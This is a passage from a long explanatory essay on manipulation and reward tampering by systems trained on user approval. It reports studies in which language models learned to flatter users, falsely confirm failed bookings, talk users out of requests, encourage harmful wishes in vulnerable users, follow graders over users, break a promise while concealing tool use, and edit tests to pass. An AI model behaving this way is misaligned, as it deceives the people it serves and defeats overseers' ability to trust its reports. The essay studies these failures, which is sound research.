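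In one example, an agent moves rocks and diamonds around a grid. The designers want diamonds in the goal area, but the reward function initially rewards rocks by mistake. If the agent passes the user's square, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also step on two squares that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. An agent that maximises the reward it receives will set both rewards to +1 and collect everything.

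Everitt and colleagues can call this tampering only because the designers had assumed that the agent would not walk around the user or touch the switches. Mathematically, the squares where it does so are like any others. Whether an action counts as tampering depends on the conditions under which the designers expected the reward to be right, and an ordinary Markov decision process doesn't include those conditions.

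Everitt and colleagues use "gaming" for a different problem, exploiting a badly written reward. Because its equation gave rejections a positive weight, a program like ELVIS would have been gaming the equation if it had rejected requests it understood. Persuading callers that it had found the right message when it hadn't would be tampering with the input to the reward, because the callers' reports would no longer reflect the state of the task. Lowering callers' standards before they gave the ratings used to fit the equation would be feedback tampering, if the designers had assumed callers would bring their own standards.

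### Incentive, ability and intention

A system can have an incentive to influence its users without acting on it. Krueger and colleagues distinguish three conditions. An incentive is present if a behaviour would improve performance, revealed if the learner would pick up that behaviour given enough capacity and experience, and pursued if the learner behaves that way. Selection between learners could reveal an incentive that was already present. A learner might still fail to pursue a revealed incentive because it had too little data or because another behaviour improved performance more.

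The actions available to a system can matter as much as its reward. Everitt and colleagues define an agent as having an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would raise its reward. ELVIS had no prompt for falsely announcing success, so by this definition it had no goal of doing so. If callers tended to believe such a prompt, adding it would have created the goal without any change to the reward.

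Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent can't gain by influencing a variable unless a path in the causal diagram leads from its actions through that variable to its reward. Even with such a path, the agent might not gain. A path clearly runs from a phone line's prompts through the caller's mood to the rating, but we need experiments to find out how much the rating changes. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) adds that an incentive has no effect on behaviour unless it enters the agent's decision problem, however people describe it.

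Carroll and colleagues deliberately leave intention out of their definition of an influence incentive. Under their definition, an incentive exists if every best policy changes the course of θ compared with doing nothing, even if the change is a side effect. For example, if developers rewarded a system purely for acting at random, and random actions happened to change people's opinions, this would count as an incentive even though the change did not increase the reward. They chose the broad definition because accidental influence can also do harm. It is broader than the sense used for Bob and the bus line, in which changing the person raises the reward.

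The bus line could lower callers' standards without anything we would call a plan. The program would only need to try both openings and keep the one with better ratings. It would need no concept of a standard, just as ELVIS had no record of how its callers spoke.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) models the strategic and accidental weakening of evaluation separately. In the strategic case, an agent has a fixed amount of effort and can use some of it to weaken the evaluation, which leaves less for the work itself. In the accidental case, evaluation covers less of the work as agents become more capable, because their output is more complex and harder to check. This decline in coverage is an assumption of the model, although the programmers who endorsed Copilot's wrong answers show how hard checking can be. Ratings can therefore become a worse measure of quality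 even if nobody influences the rater.

### The same numbers with a different story

Carroll and colleagues also describe a limit of their model. They replace Bob with Diana, who is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she doesn't want the trainer to nudge her. Once she has exercised, she is full of energy and wants it to nudge her even when she is tired.

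Diana's case has exactly the same states, actions and rewards as Bob's. Many people would still want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone. No rule based only on the mathematical structure can produce both results, because that structure is the same in both cases. The structure alone may therefore not be enough to determine which influence is legitimate.

A critic could object that the model leaves out too much, since it doesn't record whether the system gave reasons, whether what it said was true, or whether Diana had signed up for a trainer. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might separate the cases, but doubt that developers could collect everything relevant from real users. Their model also gives people no direct way to express an opinion about being changed, separate from their opinions of the system's actions.

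This problem is more fundamental than the one with the bus line. In that example, the two tactics earned identical ratings but still differed in the model, because one changed s and the other changed θ. With Bob and Diana, both systems change θ, and even someone who knew every value in the model could not tell which case it described.

Limiting the amount of influence doesn't remove the difficulty. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far a person's expected preferences under a system can differ from those they would have had under a baseline policy, and how much they can change in any one step. Someone still has to choose the baseline, and the paper notes that the appropriate choice depends partly on culture and the person's stage of development. A limit based only on the size of the change would also restrict Diana's trainer as much as Bob's conspiracy theories.

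Some designers deliberately change how raters judge. To learn a reward from people's choices between two examples of behaviour, a program needs a formula for how preferences produce choices. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies ways to influence people so that their choices fit the formula better. This closely resembles speech shaping, because the designers adapt the person to what the machine can interpret. Like the talk about bad telephone services, it also influences the rater's judgement. But it is meant to help the program learn the right reward, whereas the talk raises the rating without changing the service.

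## What language models trained on user approval have learned to do

ELVIS could choose only among prompts its designers had written. A language model composes its own replies, so training on approval can reinforce a compliment, a lie or a change of subject that its designers never considered. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what behavior such training produces.

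The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already gone through safety training. Other language models played the users and supplied their ratings. In each round, the researchers collected the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, which stood in for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and trained the model to make the well-rated replies more likely and the badly rated ones less likely. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. The conversations began from 128,000 situations across four kinds of task and lasted one or two exchanges.

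| Task | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do | How this raised the rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs or stealing | Encourage the wish and leave out its consequences | Judgement path |
| Booking a trip | Hearing nothing about a booking error | Report a booking that hadn't happened, or talk the user out of it | Concealment, sometimes with the input path |
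| Advice on a risky first step, such as trying smoking | Having taken the step and enjoyed it | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users took the step | Judgement path, through the user's mood |
| Political questions | Agreement with their views | Agree strongly, even with extreme views | Judgement path |

Concealment here means that the system hides or misreports the outcome the user is rating. It is a special case of the judgement path, because the user's false belief about the service raises the rating.

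Nobody wrote these tactics or told the model to use them, but Williams and colleagues did design users who would reward them. They acknowledge that the third task is unrealistic, since users who take the risky step go on to have a good experience. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often real people would reward such replies, but it does show how easily training produces them. The starting model behaved well in nearly all of these situations, apart from some of the risky advice and a tendency to agree about politics. The training method explored only through random variation in the model's replies. Even so, harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued.

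### Two ways to deal with a failed booking

In the booking task, a user asked for a ticket and the model tried to book it with a software tool, which returned an error. The user could see the conversation but not the tool. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, and the model learned to stop mentioning it. Sometimes it told the user the booking had gone through. Sometimes it carried on as if it had never tried to book, for example by asking for more details. Sometimes it raised doubts about the trip, such as whether the user really wanted to go to New York in that weather.

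The false confirmation only conceals the error. Raising doubts about the trip looks more like speech shaping, because the user changes the request to one the system can handle, or drops it, and the system no longer fails at it. But a caller who learns to say "retrieve" still gets the information they wanted, while the traveller who gives up on New York doesn't get a flight. Raising doubts also depends on concealing the error, because a user who knew about it would see the question about the weather quite differently.

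This second tactic is harder to discover because someone who has decided to stay at home has nothing to check, whereas the traveller with a false confirmation will find out at the airport, if not before.

Williams and colleagues then tried filtering the training data with a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, which removed conversations it classified as harmful, however well the user had rated them. In the booking task, this stopped the false confirmations, but the trained model learned to talk users out of booking instead. This tactic still earned good ratings, and the filter missed it because it resembled ordinary travel advice.

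The researchers tried four versions of the filter. One used a general instruction to look for harm, and another used a written set of principles. A third scored harm from 1 to 5 and discarded anything above 2. The last used the vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly the best, and using several together didn't always add their benefits. In the therapy and political tasks, the filter caught much of the harmful behaviour, but the model still learned it from the borderline conversations that got through.

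### Learning whom to encourage

Most people who tell a therapist about a drug problem probably don't want encouragement to keep using drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy task with two groups of users. One group had background descriptions suggesting they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and rewarded encouragement. The other group seemed independent and rewarded appropriate advice.

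Even when only 2% of users belonged to the vulnerable group, the model learned to encourage them while behaving properly with everyone else. Encouraging everyone would have lost the approval of the other 98%, so a model earned the most reward by telling the two groups apart. The result also held when the researchers used cues other than an explicit description of users as gullible.

NJFun applied one policy to every caller, so the policy had to suit the average caller. A language model can respond to each user's background, so a company that looks only at average behaviour could easily miss harmful replies to 2% of users. The trained models also often scored no worse than the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language, even when every user in training had rewarded harmful replies. When only 2% of users in training were vulnerable, the trained models and the original scored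 the same. The benchmarks don't include the cues that trigger the harmful replies.

Adding ordinary safety training made the problem easier to miss. Williams and colleagues mixed in conversations from two collections of safe and unsafe replies, which in some runs made up as much as 75% of the training data. Harmful behaviour in the therapy task fell only a little, but the benchmark scores improved, so a developer who relied on them would have concluded that the problem was under control.

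The team also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied, which it had never done in training. The model almost always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, but they are cautious about treating it as evidence of intent because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrived at its reply.

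Harmful behaviour also rose in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, so it wasn't limited to one small model. But the researchers learned little about long horizons, because training over as many as ten steps became too unstable to produce more harm than the short conversations had.

### What simulated users leave open

The simulated users show what training reinforces when people rate in a certain way, but not how many people rate that way. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority is enough. This is a good but partial answer, because that minority must still rate often enough to affect training, and their conversations must contain cues that distinguish them from other users.

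Simulated users also cannot show whether a manipulative reply would work on a person. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) cites a study with 10,101 participants in which a model's tendency to manipulate did not reliably predict how well it manipulated. A model could therefore learn many manipulative phrases from simulated users but have little effect on real ones.

The same paper describes an experiment by Sabour and others that supports the opposite worry. They gave advisers based on GPT-4o a hidden objective, and the odds that participants chose an inferior option rose five- to eightfold. Participants still rated the advisers as helpful. The researchers wrote the objective, so the influence was deliberate, and it worked by concealing the advisers' purpose. The experiment shows that people can give good ratings to advice that works against them, but it doesn't show that training on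 those ratings would produce such advice.

Simulated users can answer thousands of times, which makes it possible to train over longer conversations. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a model this way to play a seller trying to persuade a buyer to view a house. The reward did not include the buyer's approval. The researchers used a language model to estimate the buyer's beliefs about the house, and measured how much further those beliefs were from the truth at the end of the conversation than at the start.

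A seller trained to keep this score low reached 0.11, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary instruction-tuned model. That is a 77.6% reduction, although the percentage depends partly on how the team rescaled the score to run from 0 to 1. The average score for the sales task also fell, from 0.53 to 0.40, with a lot of variation between conversations.

Another seller, trained only to succeed at the task, misled buyers about as much as the model it started from (0.44 against 0.42). This is weak evidence that rewarding success doesn't encourage deception, because the seller's task score fell from 0.52 to 0.40 after training. A seller that had improved at the task might have behaved differently.

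The comparison between existing models is more informative. Instruction tuning, which typically includes training on human preferences, made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model 70% less misleading when it gave nutrition advice, but 32% more misleading as a house seller. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that such training discourages misinformation where accuracy is part of the job, but can increase it where a false impression helps. Alternatively, the tuned models may just be better at persuasion. In either case, the models created false impressions by concealing information, though nobody had asked them to mislead.

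### Hearts from real users

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a chatbot on the heart reactions that Meta AI users can attach to its replies. Users give a heart to only about one reply in a thousand. The team chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second week.

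As in the ELVIS experiment, the program learned from a model of users' reactions instead of directly from the reactions. Han and colleagues fitted that model to a million past replies, 10% of which had received a heart, to predict how likely a reply was to get one. They then trained three versions of a larger chatbot. All three were rewarded for helpfulness and safety, based on the judgements of paid annotators. For two of them, the reward also included the predicted hearts, with a small weight in one and a larger weight in the other. Real users then sent each version at least a million prompts.

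| Measure | No weight on hearts | Small weight | Larger weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hearts, compared with the first version | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score, compared with the first version | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. The replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and hearts increased most in role play, relationship support and casual companionship. The increase came mainly through the judgement path. A warmer tone may be a real improvement for someone who wants company, but the replies were less helpful by the annotators' standard.

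Han and colleagues had chosen to reward hearts, but they neither designed nor expected the goodbyes that resulted. In one example, the version with the small weight answered a user's greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat and wishing them a wonderful day. When a user typed gibberish, the version with the larger weight said goodbye repeatedly. The researchers traced this to the training data, where people often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation and replies containing "bye" were about twice as likely as average to get one.

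The goodbyes probably explain little of the increase in hearts, though. If replies with "bye" were still twice as likely as average to receive a heart, their increase from 0.72% to 2.8% of replies would have raised the overall rate by only about 2%. Most of the 28% increase must have come from something else, most likely the warmer tone. The odd goodbyes were the easiest change for the researchers to notice, and a general increase in friendliness would be much harder to recognise as a fault.

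The experiment supports part of what Williams and colleagues found with simulated users, because optimising for approval changed the chatbot's behaviour in ways that raised approval but lowered another measure of quality. Han and colleagues found nothing like the encouragement of drug use seen with simulated users, but they did not test whether the chatbot treated vulnerable users differently. The two set-ups also differ in many ways, including that Meta kept rewards for helpfulness and safety in place.

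### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company knew that something was wrong. That night it changed the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

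OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift because users sometimes prefer agreement. The model's memory of earlier conversations also seemed to make sycophancy worse in some cases.

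In its first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The blogger Simon Willison quoted the passage.

This was the judgement path again, because agreement made users like the replies more without making them better. OpenAI chose the new thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, but it hadn't set out to produce flattery, which its published guidelines for the model discouraged. The account doesn't establish how much the signal contributed, because OpenAI changed several things together and did not report a version of the update that left out only that signal.

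OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some of the company's expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the evaluation and trial results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

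The trial with users was a weak check on this fault because one of its measures, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, was also part of the new reward. A trial that counts approval will favour a model that has learned to flatter people into approving. The testers who were uneasy had relevant experience and were judging the replies for a different purpose.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems with personality, deception and reliability as reasons to hold back a model, even when users' ratings are good. It would also give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its trials, and let some users volunteer to try models early. These changes mostly concern how the company decides whether to release a model, but in its first post it had also promised to refine the training itself and to use explicit instructions to steer the model away from sycophancy.

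### How people rated risky conversations with Claude

Anthropic's researchers and two outside colleagues looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million ordinary conversations that people had with the company's assistant, Claude, over a week in December 2025 (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026, *Who's in Charge?*). To protect privacy, they had language models classify the conversations and summarise groups of similar ones.

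The researchers looked for three forms of what they call disempowerment potential: a conversation might distort the user's picture of reality, the user might hand moral judgements over to Claude, or the user might let Claude make personal decisions or write personal messages. In Anthropic's summary of the study, the potential is severe when an AI's role is so extensive that it fundamentally compromises the person's own judgement.

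Severe cases were rare. The most common form, distortion of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but less than 1% of those about software.

In the most troubling conversations, Claude repeatedly confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence agencies were spying on them. In others, it called people's partners toxic or narcissistic, or wrote romantic messages that users then sent word for word. Users generally took an active part, asking whether they were in the wrong and what to say, and returning for more guidance.

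Sharma and colleagues examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

When a conversation contained signs that the harm had actually happened, the ratings depended on the kind of harm. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief because of Claude still gave above-average ratings, but those who seemed to have acted against their own values, or adopted a moral judgement that wasn't really theirs, gave ratings well below average. Sharma and colleagues explain that the signs in these last two cases often include regret, as when someone sent a message that Claude had drafted and then wrote "it wasn't me". People who regret a conversation can rate it poorly, but someone who came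 to believe in a conspiracy during one, and still believes in it, has no reason to do so.

This fits the judgement path, with users approving of replies that agreed with them. But the study can't show that agreement caused the approval, because nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more sceptical reply, and each rating applied to a whole conversation. People who choose to leave ratings may also differ from those who don't. Someone who wants a definite answer may be both easier to please and more likely to hand over a decision. The researchers mention a lasting human wish to defer as another possible explanation.

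The researchers also couldn't follow people from one conversation to the next. They think they undercounted actual harm because many users who regretted taking Claude's advice would never have gone back to say so.

Connecting the conversations to training is even harder. In the rated data, the share with disempowerment potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. But the overall rise was gradual, and the people giving ratings may have changed or become more willing to confide in Claude. No one at Anthropic appears to have designed these patterns, but the study doesn't show that approval produced them either.

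One experiment came closer to the training process by using a preference model, which predicts which replies people would prefer. Anthropic and other developers use such models, and their predictions can serve as a reward in training. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used a preference model to choose among the answers. Choosing from more answers barely changed how often the chosen answer was disempowering. This preference model had learned to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, which may have offset the pull towards disempowering replies seen in raw thumbs-up ratings. But it did not reliably protect against disempowering replies, since it sometimes favoured them.

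### When a model works out what the grader wants

In all these cases, the reward could have reinforced particular habits, such as a cheerful goodbye, even in a model with no concept of a rating. Capable models, however, have a good deal of information about how developers train them, and might use it to work out what will score well.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model for reward-seeking. The versions came from different stages of one training run without safety training, so they weren't the o3 that the public used. The grader was an automated program that scores code, not a user.

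Telling the models what the grader wanted didn't work, because some recognised a test and one sided with users, reasoning that the graders would reward that. The researchers instead trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one way of writing a loop in Python and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both ways work equally well, so if each copy wrote loops the way the grader in its documents preferred, its belief about the grader must have guided the choice.

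Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions followed the grader more than earlier ones when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the documents instead described a conflict between two of the other three, behaviour changed much less during training. The trend was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

Højmark and colleagues then replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete its task only by using it.

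| What the documents claimed | Early version broke its promise | Late version broke its promise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, and OpenAI's leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about as often before it had read any documents, so the 87% doesn't mean that reading that the grader rewards finishing the task made it less honest. It did keep its promise after reading that the grader rewards honesty, even though the same documents claimed that the company's leaders wanted the opposite. In both cases, it mostly did what the documents said the grader rewards.

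When the model chooses a loop to suit the grader, it adapts to the grader without changing it, so it uses neither the input path nor the judgement path. Breaking the promise could involve hiding this from the user. In one example, the model wrote in its reasoning that using the tool was deception, but used it anyway and didn't tell the user. The researchers designed the conflict and planted the beliefs, but OpenAI had trained the model to produce work that scored well, without setting out to teach it to put its grader first.

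Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen this tendency. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that passed coding tests by editing the tests. On short Python tasks, swapping the grader's supposed preference changed how often the original model chose a given type of loop by 33 percentage points, compared with 86 for the cheating version. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the change rose from 2 points to 15.

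When a chatbot learns from its users' ratings, the users are also some of its graders. Such a model might flatter people because it had worked out that their approval counts, before training had rewarded any particular compliment. It could also change tactics as soon as it learned that the company had started measuring something else, such as how often people return. Højmark and colleagues didn't test this. Their evidence comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and they note that a model might reason about graders when it writes code but rely on simpler habits of pleasing people when it chats.

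## How to tell interface design from manipulation and reward tampering

We can't distinguish Bob's case from Diana's by the numbers, so the difference must lie elsewhere, such as in what the system concealed or whether the person had agreed to be influenced. Philosophers disagree about which of these facts makes influence manipulative.

### Hidden influence

In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. They contrast it with persuasion and coercion, using the example of a car dealer who wants her sales team to work late. She can persuade them by arguing that summer customers shop in the evening or by offering overtime pay, or she can coerce them by threatening their jobs. Either way, the staff know what she is doing, even if the threat leaves them only one acceptable option, so they can take her influence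 into account, which they couldn't do if it were hidden.

This definition depends heavily on awareness, as two examples about martinis show. In the first, friends tempt someone who loves martinis but shouldn't drink by showing them the finest ones. Susser and colleagues don't count this as manipulation, because the drinker can see the temptation and struggle with it. In the second, different friends know the drinker worries about gaining weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where the drinker will come across them. The drinker stays sober and agrees that this was the better choice. Susser and colleagues do count this as manipulation, because the friends secretly arranged the reasons for the decision. An influence can therefore be manipulative even if it relies on true information and leaves the person better off.

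A common worry about this definition is that people don't notice most of what influences them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein asked whether a government that puts graphic health warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology behind them. Susser and colleagues reply that it doesn't have to, because people can rely on reasonable assumptions about why the warnings are there. But if it turned out that the alcohol lobby had paid for the warnings to drive smokers to drink, the influence would count as hidden under their definition.

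By this test, the bus line's question "Where do you want to leave from?" doesn't seem manipulative. Callers may not notice that it changes their choice of verb, but they can correctly assume that the company words its questions to get usable answers. But their formal definition also covers changing someone's behaviour without the person's conscious awareness, which is a fair description of priming. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) avoids this problem by requiring the system's objective to be hidden as well as its steering, and the bus line's objective is not hidden.

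The definition also excludes open influences such as nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure, which people commonly call manipulative. Susser and colleagues answer that someone who can't resist a guilt trip has been coerced, while someone who could resist but gives in has been moved by bad reasons. This keeps the definition consistent but departs a long way from ordinary usage. Few people would call it persuasion if a chatbot responded to a low rating with increasingly hurt-sounding messages until the user raised the rating.

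### Trickery and pressure

Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) describes two accounts of manipulation that don't require it to be hidden. One treats manipulation as trickery, in which the manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, an emotion that doesn't suit the situation, or too much attention to something unimportant. Shakespeare's Iago does all of this to Othello, and a model that falsely confirms a booking at least gives the user a false belief.

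Supporters of this account disagree about who decides whether a belief or reason is faulty. Some say the manipulator must consider it faulty. ELVIS did not judge reasons as good or bad, so on this version it could never manipulate anyone. Others use an objective standard, which can apply to a program, but someone has to set it. That is much harder for how grateful a caller should feel towards a telephone service than for whether a train time is correct.

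The other account treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. In one example, a doctor makes it clear that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the patient takes it to stay on good terms. Zoltan-Ford's undisclosed restriction also exerted pressure, since participants had to try again whenever a message was rejected. But any form that rejects dates in the wrong format exerts pressure too. Most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that some manipulation works through it.

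Joining the two accounts with an "or" covers more cases but doesn't explain what the two kinds of influence have in common. Noggle has recently suggested that both induce mistakes, because people who give in to pressure act against their own better judgement. Others doubt that any definition will work. Shlomo Cohen, for example, thinks influences can only be more or less like the clearest cases of manipulation. Anne Barnhill argues that, for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than finding the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether that sort of influence is a problem. Her approach suits a designer, who has to judge a particular prompt.

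### Features that apply to a program

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) identify four features of manipulation by AI systems: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. An incentive to influence people is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. A system may have the incentive and never act on it, and an untrained network with random weights could, by extraordinary coincidence, behave manipulatively without one.

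Intent is the hardest feature to apply to a program. Susser and colleagues require it, so on their account the flattery in the GPT-4o update was not manipulation unless somebody meant to hide its influence. Carroll and colleagues use a weaker notion, in which a system has intent if its behaviour makes sense as the result of reasoning or planning about how to affect some objective. One possible test is to change what an action achieves and see whether the system adapts. If callers stopped responding to compliments and the retrained phone line began to praise their taste in destinations instead, that would suggest that pleasing callers was part of a systematic pattern. A compliment that the program tried once at random during training would not be evidence of such a pattern.

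The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers an algorithm much like ELVIS, which tries out versions of an interface and keeps those that increase some target behaviour. Philosophers have proposed several ways to classify the results:

- Manipulation doesn't require intent, so the algorithm can manipulate.
- Manipulation does require intent, so the algorithm can't, or does so only in a looser sense.
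- Manipulation is influence without concern for whether it gives people good reasons, a view that Michael Klenk defends.
- The algorithm manipulates if its designer didn't take enough care to prevent it.

Klenk's view applies easily to learned systems, but it may be too broad. A program that selects prompts by their ratings never checks whether a prompt gives people reasons, so it is equally careless whether it chooses "leave" or a lie. The last proposal is more useful because it separates these cases. A designer who checks the available prompts and finds only harmless ones has taken care. The designer of a language model can't check every reply in advance and has to look for problems in other ways.

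Covertness seems easier to measure, since researchers can ask people what they noticed. But people may misunderstand how a system works, and being asked may encourage them to say that the system changed them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires some covertness. They consider someone who knows about an influence and agrees to it persuaded, and someone who knows but doesn't agree coerced. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) more cautiously treats covertness as a good but sometimes misleading proxy for manipulation.

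Harm is hard to define because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. People change anyway, and a news service that never changed anyone's beliefs would be useless. Carroll and colleagues discuss a proposal to treat all intentional influence as manipulation, which would avoid having to decide what is harmful. They point out that a program that orders mathematics exercises to help students learn would then count as manipulative, even if the students had asked for that.

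### Five questions and six cases

These features suggest five questions about any prompt or reply that raises a rating:

1. Does the rating rise because the user's own goal is better met?
2. Would the user accept the influence if told about it?
3. Does it work around the user's reasoning?
4. Does it last beyond the task?
5. Would an informed judge whom the system had not influenced give the same rating?

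The user has to answer the second question before the influence takes effect. Carroll and colleagues suggest that platforms could ask people how they want to change, and later whether they approve of how they have changed. The later answer is useful but isn't enough by itself, because Bob would approve of his conspiracy theories once he believed them. Unlike the others, the fifth question is more about whether the rating is an accurate measurement than about how the user is treated.

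The table applies all five to cases from the earlier experiments and to an honest warning that a phone line often gets city names wrong. Experiments support some of the answers, and the others are judgements.

| Influence | User's goal better met? | Accepted if told? | Works around reasoning? | Lasts beyond the task? | Same rating from an uninfluenced judge? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
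| Priming "leave" | Perhaps slightly | Almost certainly | Yes | Possibly, with little effect | Yes |
| Rejecting free wording without announcing the rule | Depends on why | Depends on why | Mostly no | Unknown | Probably |
| Narrow questions | Often, for novices | Usually | No | May delay learning | Mostly |
| Honest warning about errors | A little | Yes | No | Until experience replaces it | No |
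| Flattery | Only if the user wants it | Some would, some wouldn't | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Talking a user out of a booking the system can't make | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Priming is worrying on only one of these questions. Callers probably don't decide to switch from "leaving" to "leave", but the choice of verb doesn't matter to them and they want the system to understand them. Suppose the system instead primed a phrase that it treated as a request for a more expensive ticket. Callers would be no more aware of the priming, but it would work against their goal and few would accept it, so covertness alone can't distinguish interface design from manipulation.

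Whether undisclosed rejection is deceptive depends on why the program rejects a request. If it really can't interpret ordinary English, "I don't understand" is true, and asking the user to rephrase is the only way to help. Zoltan-Ford's program rejected requests that the hidden experimenter could understand. A company that did this in a real product would be deceiving its customers. The participants accepted the restriction because they thought a computer needed it, so their acceptance wouldn't extend to a product that didn't need it. The restriction didn't inflate the experiment's satisfaction ratings, since the restricted group became no more satisfied.

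Narrow questions work more by changing the caller's situation than by changing the caller's mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this distinction with Joel Rudinow's story of a man who pretends to be suicidal to get admitted to a hospital. A police officer believes him and takes him there. The psychiatrist sees that he is pretending, but the hospital's rules require her to admit him at the officer's request. The man influenced the officer through deception and the psychiatrist by limiting her options. A caller asked "Which sender?" is slightly like the psychiatrist, because only one kind of answer will work.

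Some philosophers call both kinds of influence manipulation, while others reserve the word for the kind used on the officer. The label matters little for narrow questions, because the caller can see the restriction and usually benefits from it. The restriction becomes objectionable if it hides an option the caller would want, as when a railway's phone line asks only about new journeys and never mentions that it also handles refunds.

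The honest warning has the opposite pattern to priming. It is open and true, and callers can use it to speak more carefully. But if it also lowers their standards, the score will rise even though the service hasn't improved. The uninfluenced judge in the fifth question should therefore know everything about the call but keep the standards that the designers expected callers to bring. Otherwise, a judge who had heard the warning would count as informed and might be as lenient as the callers. The size and even the direction of the warning's effect on ratings are uncertain, since the experiments on expectations described earlier found that ratings can move either way.

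Flattery is a hard case for the hidden-influence account. In Fogg and Nass's experiment, it worked even on people who knew the praise was empty, so the influence was at least partly visible to them. Defenders of the account could reply that people didn't know how much the praise was affecting them. That may be true, but they would then have to answer Sunstein's question about how much people need to know.

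People would also differ on whether they accept flattery. Someone chatting for company might welcome a compliment from a machine and lose nothing by it. But the participants in the sycophancy experiments who thought they were getting objective advice would probably have objected if they had known the model was set up to take their side.

Talking someone out of a booking does badly on every question, even if the model never lies. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar tactic, in which someone tells another person about real recent plane crashes to keep them from boarding a flight. The weather in New York may really be bad, but the traveller reasonably assumes that the model mentions it for their benefit, when its effect is to hide a failed booking. As with the cigarette warnings paid for by the alcohol lobby, the information is true, but the person is mistaken about why they are being given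 it.

When the answers conflict, informed acceptance seems the best guide to whether the user has a complaint. It explains why priming is harmless and why the second group of martini friends did something questionable, even though the drinker benefited. It is an incomplete guide because people can accept things that are bad for them, and manipulation may sometimes be justified without their acceptance, as when an interrogator tricks a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Asking first matters more when the influence works around someone's reasoning or leaves a lasting change.

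### Wronging the user and corrupting the measurement

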